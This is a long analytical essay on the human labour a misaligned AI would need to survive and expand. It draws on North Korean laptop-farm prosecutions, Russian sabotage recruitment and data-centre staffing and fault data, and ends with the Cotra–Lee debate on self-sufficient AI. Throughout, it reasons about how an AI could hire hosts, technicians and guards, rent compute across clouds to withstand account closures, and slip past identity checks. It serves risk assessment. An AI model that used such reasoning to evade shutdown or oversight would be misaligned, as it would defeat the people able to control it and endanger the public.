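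Governments that have publicly blamed Russia have imposed limited penalties. Poland closed three Russian consulates between November 2024 and November 2025, but the sabotage continued. ICCT lists one case that involved Russian operatives and nine more that involved people with ties to Russia's intelligence services. An AI with no human allies would lack such help and would have to hire even its intermediaries.

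An AI also has no territory of its own. Once the authorities find its computers, they can cut the power, so the AI would have to keep its operations more secret than Russia has, with less help. Running copies in several countries would reduce the danger from any single raid, but each site would need its own workers, who would leave records. If a government chose to protect the AI's machines, exposure abroad might harm the AI as little as it has harmed Russia.

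## North Korean laptop farms: paying people to host machines

North Korea has paid people abroad to do the same small job at the same address for months or years, which Russia rarely paid its saboteurs to do. Its government earns foreign currency by having skilled IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. An American company that hires one of them ships a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. A paid resident accepts the parcel, switches the laptop on and keeps it online. The worker then connects to it from China, Russia or elsewhere, and appears to the company to be working in the United States. Investigators call a home that holds such machines a laptop farm.

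The law firm Baker McKenzie reports a US Treasury estimate that these IT worker schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024. The workers also use helpers to open accounts and attend interviews, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly by several governments. An AI that is good at desk work could do the remote jobs itself, but it would still have to pay someone to host the machines.

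### Christina Chapman's house

Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, ran one of the largest schemes of this kind that US prosecutors have charged. She worked with the overseas workers from October 2020 to October 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*. The workers got many of their jobs through staffing agencies and received more than $17.1 million in pay.

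*Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), from the US tax agency, the IRS, counts 309 American companies, two international ones and 68 stolen identities in the scheme. Some figures changed during the case. The plea announcement had put the number of identities at more than 70, and the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024) had put the revenue at $6.8 million or more.

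Besides keeping the laptops running, Chapman attached notes to them recording the company and identity that went with each. She shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Wages also came into her bank accounts, and she forged payroll cheques and sent the proceeds overseas.

Federal agents searched her home in October 2023 and took more than 90 laptops. They arrested her the following May, and she pleaded guilty in February 2025. On 24 July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. He also ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 that was due to go to the North Koreans and to pay a judgment of $176,850, which Fortune (2025) reports is the amount she had charged for her help.

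### One per cent of the wages

Chapman's fees came to about 1% of what the workers earned. Other helpers received a larger share, but still a small one.

| Case | Period | Revenue, at least | Helpers' pay | Share | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | October 2020 to October 2023 | $17.1 million | $176,850 | 1% | 102 months |
| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% | 18 months |
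| Erick Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | $943,069 | $89,000 | 9% | 18 months |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | 2021 to October 2024 | $5 million | $696,000 | 14% | 108 months (Kejia), 92 months (Zhenxing) |

The figures for Knoot and Prince come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Prince's case involved other alleged helpers, so the total paid to helpers may have been higher in that case. The sentences for the Wangs come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

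Chapman earned about $59,000 a year. If she had 90 laptops throughout, she earned roughly $55 a month for each, while each brought in about $5,300 a month in wages. An AI with a skilled professional's income could easily pay such fees.

The basic job also takes little skill. Fortune describes paid helpers who keep the laptops and turn them on each morning. Some also installed remote-access software, which anyone who can follow instructions could do.

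The work is also easy to supervise, because a worker who cannot connect knows immediately that something is wrong and can message the host. This is the favourable case in the earlier arithmetic, where the hirer sees a failure at once and can turn to somebody else. The hirers sometimes had another host available. One customer of Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold false accounts and arranged hosting, asked for a laptop to be sent from one of Didenko's farms to Chapman's.

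Money was harder to supervise, because a host who receives wages can keep them and the hirer cannot sue. North Korean workers have sometimes used intimidation instead. They hired people to appear at the homes of laptop farm operators, according to an FBI notice quoted in Greig (2026), *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*.

Kejia Wang supervised at least five other people in the United States who together hosted hundreds of computers. An AI could not have built trust by meeting people in person, as Wang did when he travelled to China twice in 2023 to see others involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean.

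Didenko is a closer parallel. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* describes how he paid people to host computers at homes in Virginia, Tennessee and California while he was based in Kyiv. His farms held about 79 computers at one point. His business suggests that someone can run laptop farms from another continent, although he was a human who could deal with banks and build a reputation among customers.

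### Forty homes in Texas

US authorities have searched more and more of these homes. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, and the seizure of about 200 computers, 29 financial accounts and 21 websites. The 29 searches seem to include eight from the Wang investigation in October 2024, when agents recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. The other 21 took place between 10 and 17 June 2025 and yielded about 137 laptops.

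In November 2025 the Justice Department announced four guilty pleas and more than $15 million in civil forfeitures, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025). Didenko received a 60-month sentence in February 2026. By early May, courts had sentenced eight American hosts in five months, most recently Knoot and Prince.

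The largest set of searches so far came in the last full week of September 2026, when the FBI went to more than 40 homes in Texas. The Justice Department (2026) said about 187 devices were seized in the operation. In October it also announced charges against 14 people and the arrest of two of them, both Americans. The indictment alleges that the group held jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 and collected about $3 million (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). The department did not tell Greig whether the indictment was connected to the Texas searches.

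On 28 October the US Treasury also imposed sanctions on Russians and North Koreans it accused of laundering or managing the workers' earnings (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

The searches have probably removed only a small part of the business. Chapman's 90 laptops brought in about $5.7 million a year, or $63,000 each. At that rate, earning $800 million would take about 12,600 laptops, and the 187 devices from Texas would be about 1.5% of them. The estimate is crude because some of the money comes from freelance work or other countries and needs no American host. If only a tenth of the money depended on hosted laptops, the Texas share would be about 15%. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the FBI, also expects the effect to be limited and mostly local, according to Otto.

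The farms may be getting smaller. Investigators found an average of about nine devices per location in the October 2024 searches, between six and seven in the June 2025 searches, and fewer than five in the Texas searches. They chose the sites in different ways, and some were only suspected farms, so these averages are weak evidence on their own. But the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) also reports a shift towards more farms with fewer laptops in each.

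A search of a large farm can interrupt many jobs at once. An FBI official quoted in North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) said each seized laptop potentially represents one company. By that measure, the search of Chapman's home could have interrupted work at about 90 companies in a single day.

Spreading the laptops across more houses, however, makes it more likely that at least one house will be searched. Suppose each host has a 20% chance of being searched in a given year, independently of the others. If one house holds all 90 laptops, there is a 20% chance of losing them all. If 18 houses hold five each, losing them all is very unlikely, but the chance of at least one search rises to 98%. The expected number of lost laptops is 18 either way. Smaller farms therefore protect the hirer's income but make the scheme harder to keep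 secret, because any one search can give investigators a witness and records that lead to the other farms.

### What gave the schemes away

The announcements about Chapman do not explain what first led agents to her house or credit an informant, but they describe several kinds of evidence that could have exposed her or helped convict her.

The scheme left traces in government records. It sent false information to the Department of Homeland Security on more than 100 occasions and created false tax liabilities for more than 70 people, any of whom might have asked why they owed tax on a job they had never held. It also left a trail of payments, because wages from many employers went to accounts that Chapman controlled. The tax agency's criminal investigators worked on the case with the FBI.

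Employers' own checks have become more important. The FBI said cooperation with the private sector was central to the Texas operation, and CrowdStrike had been watching its customers' networks for signs of these workers. The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable and that strict filters could shut out honest applicants.

People can also inform on one another, and investigators want them to. The State Department has offered rewards of up to $5 million for information about Chapman's associates and, in later cases, about the schemes' finances. These offers don't show that informants started the cases.

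Even if Chapman had told nobody, the employers, the banks and the tax agency would still have had records.

An AI that paid a person to house its own computer would avoid some of these risks. The host would not need a stolen identity, a false tax return or a laptop from an employer who might become suspicious, and hosting a machine for somebody else can be lawful. The North Korean cases therefore probably overstate how quickly ordinary hosting would attract attention, though payments and addresses would still leave a trail.

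### Years of service and a single search

Chapman's farm ran for three years, Prince's work lasted about four, and the Wang group lasted about three or more. The robots-first scenario allows perhaps a year for building the robots, so all three lasted long enough to cover that period. Of the cases in the table, only Knoot's was close to being as short as a year.

The durations are not a fair sample, however. Like the lists of Russian recruits, they leave out hosts who have not been caught and people who agreed to host but quit after a week. The hosts in the sample also started when few employers were looking for such schemes. A host who started in 2026 would face a dedicated federal programme and companies that know what to check for.

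After years of service, the hosts were caught in Arizona, Tennessee and New Jersey, where American police could reach them. Most of the people who hired them stayed out of reach. Ten of the people charged in October 2026 are in China, according to Otto, and eight of the defendants in the Wang case were still at large in April. Investigators used search warrants to seize the machines and, in Chapman's case, notes matching each one to a company and an identity. She presumably needed those notes to manage 90 laptops, which is another example of the conflict Shapiro describes between control and secrecy.

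A loyal host could do little about a search. Knoot's role ended on 8 August 2023, when the FBI searched his home. He then resisted the investigation by making false statements and destroying evidence, perhaps mainly to protect himself, but this did not keep the farm going. An honest guard would have done less for a hirer he knew nothing about.

The record seems to show that hired hosts can provide a steady service for years, but also that each physical site gives the authorities a place where they can stop some of the work. A search does less harm to a hirer who can do without that site. North Korea usually can, because a worker who loses a laptop in one house can apply for another job and have the next laptop sent elsewhere.

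### From laptops to a large AI model

An AI might not be able to replace a lost site so easily, since the laptops in these schemes did very little of the work. They gave a skilled person somewhere else a way into the employers' networks. A farm could likewise give an AI already running in a data centre an apparent home address from which to hold a job, but it would not give the AI a new place to run.

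Karnofsky's illustrative human-level system needs about 10^14 operations per second. If an ordinary work laptop manages 10^12, Chapman's 90 machines would together reach 9 × 10^13, slightly less than one copy needs. Karnofsky's argument involves several hundred million copies. Even one copy would be optimistic, because a large model split across 90 laptops would have to pass data between them constantly, and a home network would slow it badly.

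A laptop farm also needs far less power and cooling than a large data centre. At about 50 watts each, 90 laptops draw 4.5 kilowatts, roughly as much as three portable heaters. A house can supply that, and an open window may be enough to remove the heat. Keeping a large data centre running takes more work than switching on laptops in the morning.

North Korea's laptop farms would be a closer comparison for a power-seeking AI if capable models came to need much less computing power, which *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* treats as possible. A model that fitted on one good laptop could run in a spare room, and losing that room would matter little if other copies were running elsewhere. For now, the machines that run a large model have to sit close together with fast connections between them, so an AI that depended on such a cluster could not spread it across forty homes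 as North Korea does with its laptops.

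## Data centres: the physical work of keeping AI hardware running

A large AI model runs on thousands of chips in one building, and electricians and technicians have to go there to keep them working. A site with 10,000 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations per second (roughly what the leading chips of 2024 could do), could run up to 100,000 copies of Karnofsky's illustrative human-level system. The real number would be lower because chips rarely work at full speed.

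### Electricians at triple pay

Electricians are among the hardest workers to find for such a site. *Data Center Labor Shortage* (Voltgrid News, 2026), citing a CNBC report, describes electricians leaving Abilene, Texas, in November 2026 for sites that paid at least three times as much. In Georgia, data centres were competing with other projects for skilled builders, according to a survey covered in *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026). *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that the same demand was raising wages in the skilled trades and the cost of homes. Killian warned in June that even projects with billions in funding could face delays (*AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, 2026).

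The trade group Associated Builders and Contractors estimated that the United States needed 349,000 more construction workers in 2026. This widely quoted figure covers the whole construction industry, not just data centres.

The Abilene case suggests that a single rich buyer can hire electricians quickly by paying more, which delays other projects. Buyers can't all do this at once, because training an electrician takes years. A misaligned AI that wanted one site might therefore outbid its neighbours, but one that wanted fifty would be bidding against the largest technology companies. Tripling local wages would also probably attract attention.

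Robots now do a small part of the building work. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* describes a pilot in which a robot from DEWALT and August Robotics drilled more than 90,000 holes in floors. The makers report 99.97% accuracy and a saving of roughly 80 weeks across ten projects. However, the robot only drills downwards and cannot do other building work, such as wiring.

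Technicians then have to install and connect the machines. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research paper, describes how technicians fit the longer network links. A technician cleans an optical cable and a transceiver, a small part that converts between light and electrical signals, then plugs the cable into the transceiver. Some cables contain eight or more fibres, and each fibre needs its own inspection because a speck of dirt can make a link fail intermittently for months.

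This work also has to be repeated. Operators replace their servers about every 41 months on average, according to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026). At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips, eight to a server, would replace about 30 of its 1,250 servers a month. An AI could keep old machines for longer, but eventually it would need new chips from factories that depend on their workers' tacit knowledge, which is unwritten skill gained through practice.

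### Staff for the finished building

Data centres need people on site day and night. *The Heartbeat of the Digital World Runs on People* (2026), an Equinix blog post, mentions thousands of staff who work around the clock in the company's buildings worldwide, including experts in electrical systems, cooling and networks.

In the 2026 survey by Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, 53% of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and 28% had lost staff to competitors. The share short of electrical skills rose from 25% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. The same percentage were short of junior and mid-level operations staff.

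Higher pay has not solved the staffing shortage. In Uptime Institute's *2025 Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey* (2025), 55% of respondents said their organisation's spending on salaries had risen over the previous year, but hiring was harder in 2026. Higher pay may still have helped, since demand was growing at the same time. Kalser (2026), in *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*, reports advice from the staffing firm Kelly Services to recruit from telecommunications and from the companies that run the power grid. Recruiting from grid companies could, however, delay the grid connections that the data centre industry is also waiting for.

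These surveys cover whether operators find hiring difficult, not how long vacancies last or how many machines stop as a result. Nearly half the operators did not report trouble finding candidates. A misaligned AI that needed a dozen technicians would probably find them, but it would have to offer jobs that looked at least as good as those at known companies, and then keep the people it had trained.

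### 220 faults in 54 days

Meta has published unusually detailed records of what breaks in a large cluster of AI chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its paper on a family of language models, covers 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. Something unexpected interrupted the job 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in the fast memory attached to the chips caused another 72. The yearly rate of these 220 faults per chip is

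220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1%

For 10,000 chips, that makes about 2.5 faults a day. The published table gives the 148 as 30.1% of all interruptions, but the correct share is 35%. The same error lowers the paper's total for all chip-related faults from 64% to 58.7%.

Newer figures from Meta are better. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report on a recurring job with about 32,000 chips. The comparison below again assumes eight chips per server.

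| Measure | Llama 3 (2024) | Later Meta job (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected interruptions | 419 | 678 |
| Caused by the chip or its memory | 220 (53%) | 205 (30%) |
| Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Chip and memory faults per chip per year | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Chip and memory faults per day for 10,000 chips | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Part of this fall may come from a change in how faults were labelled. The newer count lists 122 faults in devices on the server's internal connections, and some of those devices were chips. If all 122 were chip faults, the yearly rate would be about 5%. The improvement may also be smaller in larger jobs. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate for a 100,000-chip job at one failure every 18 minutes, which is nearly three times as many failures per chip as in the smaller job.

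### Which faults need a visit

The Llama 3 team needed "significant manual intervention" only three times in the 54 days. Software kept the job going by restarting it, but somebody still had to deal with the broken hardware afterwards, so technicians may have made more than three repairs.

Restarting a job on the same hardware is sometimes enough to fix a failure. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites two very different success rates, 22.7% at the Chinese company ByteDance and 73% in a study of a 256-chip system. Meta's two jobs had 4.7 and 2.9 interruptions a day per 10,000 chips, counting all causes. At those success rates, restarts would leave roughly one to four of these a day unfixed.

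Some of those would need only a remote reset or a software fix. Operators also withdraw machines that they only suspect are faulty. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which followed 504 chips for 55 days, warns that the machines taken out of service do not match hardware defects one to one. As a rough check, *ReviveMoE* (2026) gives a hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month from IBM. If that rate refers to servers, a site with 1,250 of them would have one or two failures a day, many of which only the manufacturer could repair.

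One to four visits a day is a modest amount of work for a site of this size, and an AI could do much of the thinking involved. Meta's diagnostic software identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that its engineers had deliberately caused. Interruptions from corrupted calculations were harder to diagnose. Engineers traced 37 of them to just seven servers, and some of those investigations took days.

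The visit often follows a simple routine. Hong and colleagues explain that when a network link fails, a technician first pulls out the transceiver, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in, which works surprisingly often. If the fault returns, the technician cleans the transceiver and the fibre, then replaces them, and finally replaces the card or switch behind them. An AI could give these instructions over a headset. But a careless technician may leave the site worse than before, because brushing against neighbouring cables can cause new faults in them.

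Most repairs can wait. Hong and colleagues report that they are usually done within days, or within hours if urgent, and Meta keeps spare chips ready to take over. If nobody repaired anything, the failure rates above would put between a fifth and two thirds of the servers out of action within a year, assuming that the faults were spread evenly and each one disabled a whole server. The remaining servers might be enough to keep an AI running for the year it needs to build its robots in the robots-first scenario. Each fault would also disrupt the AI less than it did Meta. In Meta's older training method, one broken chip stopped the whole job, whereas in a cluster that runs many separate copies of a model, a fault stops only the copies that depend on the affected server.

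### Power and cooling

A power or cooling failure is far more urgent, because it can stop every machine in the building at once. Such failures were rare in Meta's records (cooling accounted for two of the 678 interruptions in the later job), but Meta has experienced staff looking after its buildings.

In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 47% of operators reported an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in the 2020 survey. Only 85 operators answered the question about the main cause of their latest such outage, and 56% of them named power. Weak points in the power system include the generators, the battery units that carry the load until the generators start, and the switches that change from one supply to the other.

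Operators protect against outages mainly by buying more equipment than they need. In the survey, 44% usually had two complete sets of power equipment, and another 40% had one spare unit beyond what the load required. A single cause can still disable both the main equipment and the spare, just as it can stop both workers when two are hired for every step. Of the operators with a damaging outage, 89% thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

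An AI could help by watching every sensor. Among operators, 71% would already let a properly trained AI analyse sensor data or rank alarms, but only 16% would let it change the configuration of electrical or mechanical equipment by itself. An AI in charge of its own site would not face this reluctance. It could leave a broken chip for a few days, but it would still need a qualified electrician nearby when a switch burned out at night.

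### Renting, sharing or owning

A customer can pay for this work in three ways. It can rent computing by the hour from a cloud company, which owns the machines. It can buy machines and place them in someone else's building, which is called colocation. Or it can run its own site.

| Arrangement | Who does the physical work | Who can stop the machines | Who might notice something |
|---|---|---|---|
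| Renting by the hour | The cloud company's staff | The cloud company | The cloud company, which sees the account, the payments and how heavily the servers run |
| Own machines in a shared building | The landlord's staff, with some help from the customer's technicians | The landlord or the power company | The landlord, who sees the payments and the electricity use, and anyone who handles the machines |
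| Own site | The owner's employees and contractors | The power company, or police who enter the site | Builders, employees, suppliers, permit officials and the power company |

Renting servers exposes a hirer to the fewest people, because the people who repair them don't need to know which customer is using them. But the cloud company can close the account at any time.

Colocation gives the customer more privacy about what the machines are doing. According to Uptime Institute, colocation companies lack access to figures on how heavily their customers' servers run and would have to ask for them. But somebody has to buy the machines and sign the contract for the space, and anyone who did this for an AI could keep the hardware.

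Companies in the survey estimated that 46% of their computing work now runs in outside facilities and 44% in their own data centres. This is the first time outside facilities have had the larger share. Yet 68% named data security as an obstacle to using the cloud, and few large organisations want to move everything out of their own buildings. The estimates count workloads, not electricity, so they don't show who owns the largest AI clusters.

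Owning a data centre would free a misaligned AI from a landlord, but it would then need its own permit, grid connection and paid staff, and the authorities could still cut the power. Generators would help only as long as fuel deliveries continued. Renting from several companies might serve the AI better for a while, since losing one account would stop only the copies running there. North Korea copes with the loss of a laptop farm in the same way. This protection would end once governments knew how to recognise the AI's accounts and told every large cloud company to search for them.

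How well a cloud company knows its customers therefore matters a great deal. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was not binding, and a final rule along the same lines would leave gaps, such as an American company acting for an AI, which would not count as a foreign customer.

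An identity check also can't show who is giving instructions to the person who signs. The remote workers in Christina Chapman's scheme got jobs under stolen identities, even though employers usually examine applicants more closely than cloud companies examine customers with a working credit card. Requiring identity checks would still force an AI to involve a real person or steal someone's identity, and either would give investigators a lead. It would not stop an AI from misusing computing power that its developer had already paid for.

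### Guards at the gate

Guarding seems easy to buy, because the first two arrangements include it with the building and any owner can hire a security company. Hired guards deter thieves and vandals, check visitors and raise the alarm, which is what most sites need.

Robots have begun to share this work. In March 2026, *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece are now guarding some of* (Angelo, 2026) described four-legged robots patrolling some of the largest data centres in the United States for intruders, leaks and overheating equipment. *Robot dogs patrol AI data centers slashing human guard costs* reports that operators use them to support human guards, not to replace them. Ghost Robotics, which makes one of the models, puts the cost of a guard at about $150,000 and suggests employing one guard and a robot instead of two guards. If that is a yearly cost, a $300,000 robot would pay for itself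 after two years, not counting repairs. The robot can report an intruder, but a person still has to deal with the intrusion.

Hired guards would not help much against the police or an army. A security guard has no legal right to keep out officers with a warrant, and one who tried would risk prison for a wage. Higher pay might persuade a few guards to resist briefly, but they would still lack the numbers and weapons to win. In a rented building, the guards work for the landlord, who would normally cooperate with a court.

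A large cluster also depends on the power grid outside its fence. When thousands of chips pause or restart together, the power draw of a site like the one Meta used for Llama 3 can change by tens of megawatts. The lines that carry this much electricity run across open country, where guards at the site can't protect them. Only a government, or an armed group strong enough to hold territory, could keep a site running against the wishes of the surrounding state. An AI might win such an ally, but it would need to offer more than wages, and the ally could also switch off the machines.

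### Robots among the racks

Robots could reduce the need for technicians sooner than the need for guards or electricians. Hong and colleagues at Microsoft describe five levels of automation, from level 0, with no automation, to level 4, where machines make every repair without human supervision. At level 2, robots do particular tasks while people supervise or steer them. In 2024 the team was working between levels 2 and 3 and thought a fully self-maintaining data centre was many years away.

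One prototype robot pushed its gripper between cables to pull out a transceiver, and another cleaned the fibres. The cleaning robot inspected eight fibres in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, although the whole operation took a few minutes. When it could not get a part clean, it requested human help. The variety of parts and the dense cabling caused the most trouble. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* now sets out a wider aim of having robots handle hardware from first assembly to removal.

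*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent laboratory test of one common job, in which a robot arm unplugged a network cable, brushed its end against a cleaning pad and plugged it back in. The researchers trained the system on about 100 human demonstrations for each phase and gave each version 48 attempts. The best version combined views from two cameras and succeeded 76% of the time at grasping and reinserting the cable, against 36% for a version with one camera. With so few attempts, the best version's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 85%.

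The test was also much easier than the real job. The researchers, from the chip company Analog Devices, left every other socket on the board empty because their two-fingered gripper could not work cleanly among neighbouring cables. In a real rack those cables carry live traffic, and although a robot can try again after missing a socket, knocking a neighbouring cable loose creates another repair.

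Meta is now testing robots in working data centres. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, says a pair of two-armed robots has been practising cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are still slower than technicians and work under supervision, which puts them at about level 2. Another robot arm is learning to switch servers off and on, and machines in New Albany, Ohio, push loose components back into place.

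One Meta worker thought a successful cabling robot could remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs, but nobody has published success rates from these trials. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim Robotics, sees "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". Meta has also acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are some of the newest AI hardware.

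Simpler robots are already in regular use. Meta uses robots at several sites to move heavy racks and track inventory. The inventory robots struggle with corners and cannot tell a green warning light from a red one. NTT Data has put a wheeled robot with basic claws into 15 data centres to measure temperature and humidity and do small tasks, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*.

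If the trials succeed, an AI with its own site could need far fewer people to reseat parts and swap cables, which would leave fewer people who could report it. It would still need people for most of the work on power and cooling. Meta has started programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year.

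## How many people an AI would need, and how skilled

A dozen technicians might keep a data centre running for a year or two, but the factories that make replacement chips depend on mines, power plants and transport, all of which employ people. To keep running for longer than that, an AI would need to know how many of these workers were essential and whether untrained people could replace them.

### Self-sufficient AI

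A self-sufficient AI would need no people. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, together with their chips and the industry that makes and powers those chips, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Ability alone would not meet this definition. Suppose an AI could run power plants through robots, but people still ran them. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build the robots before the grid failed. Cotra likes this about the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and thinks people who doubt this have a real disagreement with her about the future.

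The AIs could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for them. Cotra expects a period along the way when people still do odd tasks throughout the system and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

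In her conversation with Lee, she proposes a weaker milestone that would come earlier, in which a thousand people doing unskilled physical work sustain an AI population. They would wear cameras on their heads, and the AI would direct them through earpieces. She also imagines millions of robots, with people doing the remaining work, as in a nearly automated factory where somebody still picks things up and puts them down. She thinks this kind of milestone will matter more to policymakers than complete self-sufficiency.

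### Tens of millions or a few thousand

Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but she knows of no map of the people and machines the whole supply chain requires. She would like someone to make one and track the number over time. She says that whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 matters a great deal for judging the risk of a takeover. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" might be enough.

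Lee agrees that a society run through earpieces would be possible long before robots could replace people, perhaps by a decade or more, but he disagrees about how many people it would need. He first suggests tens of millions, then says he does not know whether it is millions or hundreds of millions. In his exchange with Cotra, the difficulty is the last 1% of jobs, such as mining, logging and replacing cables. Lee argues that robots may do the rest, but the people who do that 1% would have to be spread across too many places to live in one area.

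Suppose, for illustration, that the AI industry depends on 30 million people and robots take over 99% of their work. The remaining work would need 300,000 people if it could be combined into full-time jobs. Robots would have to do 99.99% of the work to reduce that number to 3,000. But Lee argues that scattered hours do not form full-time jobs. If the supply chain had 50,000 sites and each needed one person present at all hours, it would need 210,000 people working 40-hour weeks, however little each of them had to do.

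The second estimate is probably too high. Many faults, including most broken chips in a data centre, can wait for a travelling repair crew. An AI could also store spare parts and abandon sites that mainly serve human customers. But a chip factory needs most of its staff and suppliers whether it makes chips for one AI or for a whole industry, so a smaller AI population would not need proportionally fewer people.

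Lee also argues that a thousand would be an odd number to stop at, because an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. On this view, an AI that could get by with a thousand people would be close to needing none. The period Cotra worries about might then be short, though it could still be long enough for the AI.

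The number also depends on whether the AI can buy what it needs from the ordinary economy. Tens of millions of people already mine, ship and manufacture for wages, and an AI with money could buy what they make without their knowing or caring who it was for. It would need its own workforce only if it could no longer do this. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AIs better than any human expert at remote work could probably use human labour to build robots for themselves, and might be using those robots to run their own chip supply within a year or two. If that is right, the AI would need people's cooperation for only a year or two, which is much easier to get than the permanent labour of 30 million workers.

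### What the textbooks leave out

Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong if those settings aren't used.

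Cotra replies that companies can profit from automating these jobs, so they will train AI systems on the tacit knowledge involved. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI might manage without that training by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Lee is not sure that the first reply works. He expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, and asks whether replacing the remaining people would make the factories much more productive. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is growing faster than supply, so there will be strong pressure to build more factories. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects the shortage may be of expertise, which is hard to move from Taiwan to America even with the experts' help. Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation, points to the thousands of components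 further up the supply chain, where automating any one process brings a smaller reward. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of those.

Lee's thought experiment overstates one difficulty for an AI that hires people, because the experts still exist and the AI could try to pay them. But it would then depend on specialists who are few and already have good jobs, rather than on unskilled people with earpieces. Learning by trial and error would avoid this dependence, but it would ruin chips and take months that an AI in a hurry might not have.

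### Two times three times two

Forethought tried to estimate how much AI direction could add to manual work. In its proposal, which resembles Cotra's, workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them and gives each one specific advice in real time. The AI could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate many people on one project. Forethought concludes that physical output might rise about tenfold before robots replaced people. That figure is the product of three factors (2 × 3 × 2 = 12), rounded down, and Forethought labels the work a rough research note.

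| Factor | Size | Basis | Fewer people for the same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | Yes |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm | Yes |
| More manual workers | 2 | A guess about office workers moving into manual jobs | No |

The first factor comes from studies of how much output varies among people in mostly manual jobs. In one study, the standard deviation was 20% of the average, so a worker three standard deviations above average would produce 1.6 times as much as an average worker. A similar study gives 1.9 times. If output follows a normal distribution, about one worker in 740 is that good. (Forethought puts such a worker at the 99.97th percentile, but the correct figure is the 99.87th.) A factor of two therefore assumes that an AI can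 turn an average worker into one of the very best. Raising an average worker's output by one standard deviation would increase it by 20% to 30%. Some of the difference between workers also comes from effort, and some from strength and dexterity, which instructions through an earpiece cannot improve.

For firms, Forethought goes up only two standard deviations, because it accepts that AI would be slow to improve things like the quality of a firm's equipment. The best firms may also employ better workers, in which case the first two factors partly double-count the same gain.

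No study supports the third factor. Forethought says only that moving office workers into manual jobs "could easily be another 2X". That would raise the whole economy's output but would not let an employer do the same job with fewer people.

The total is about 2.6 with the low ends of the ranges and no extra workers, and nearly 15 with the high ends. Only the first two factors, which together come to six, affect how many people an AI would need. Dividing 30 million by six leaves five million, still far more than a few thousand coerced people or willing defectors. Robots would have to account for most of the reduction Cotra has in mind.

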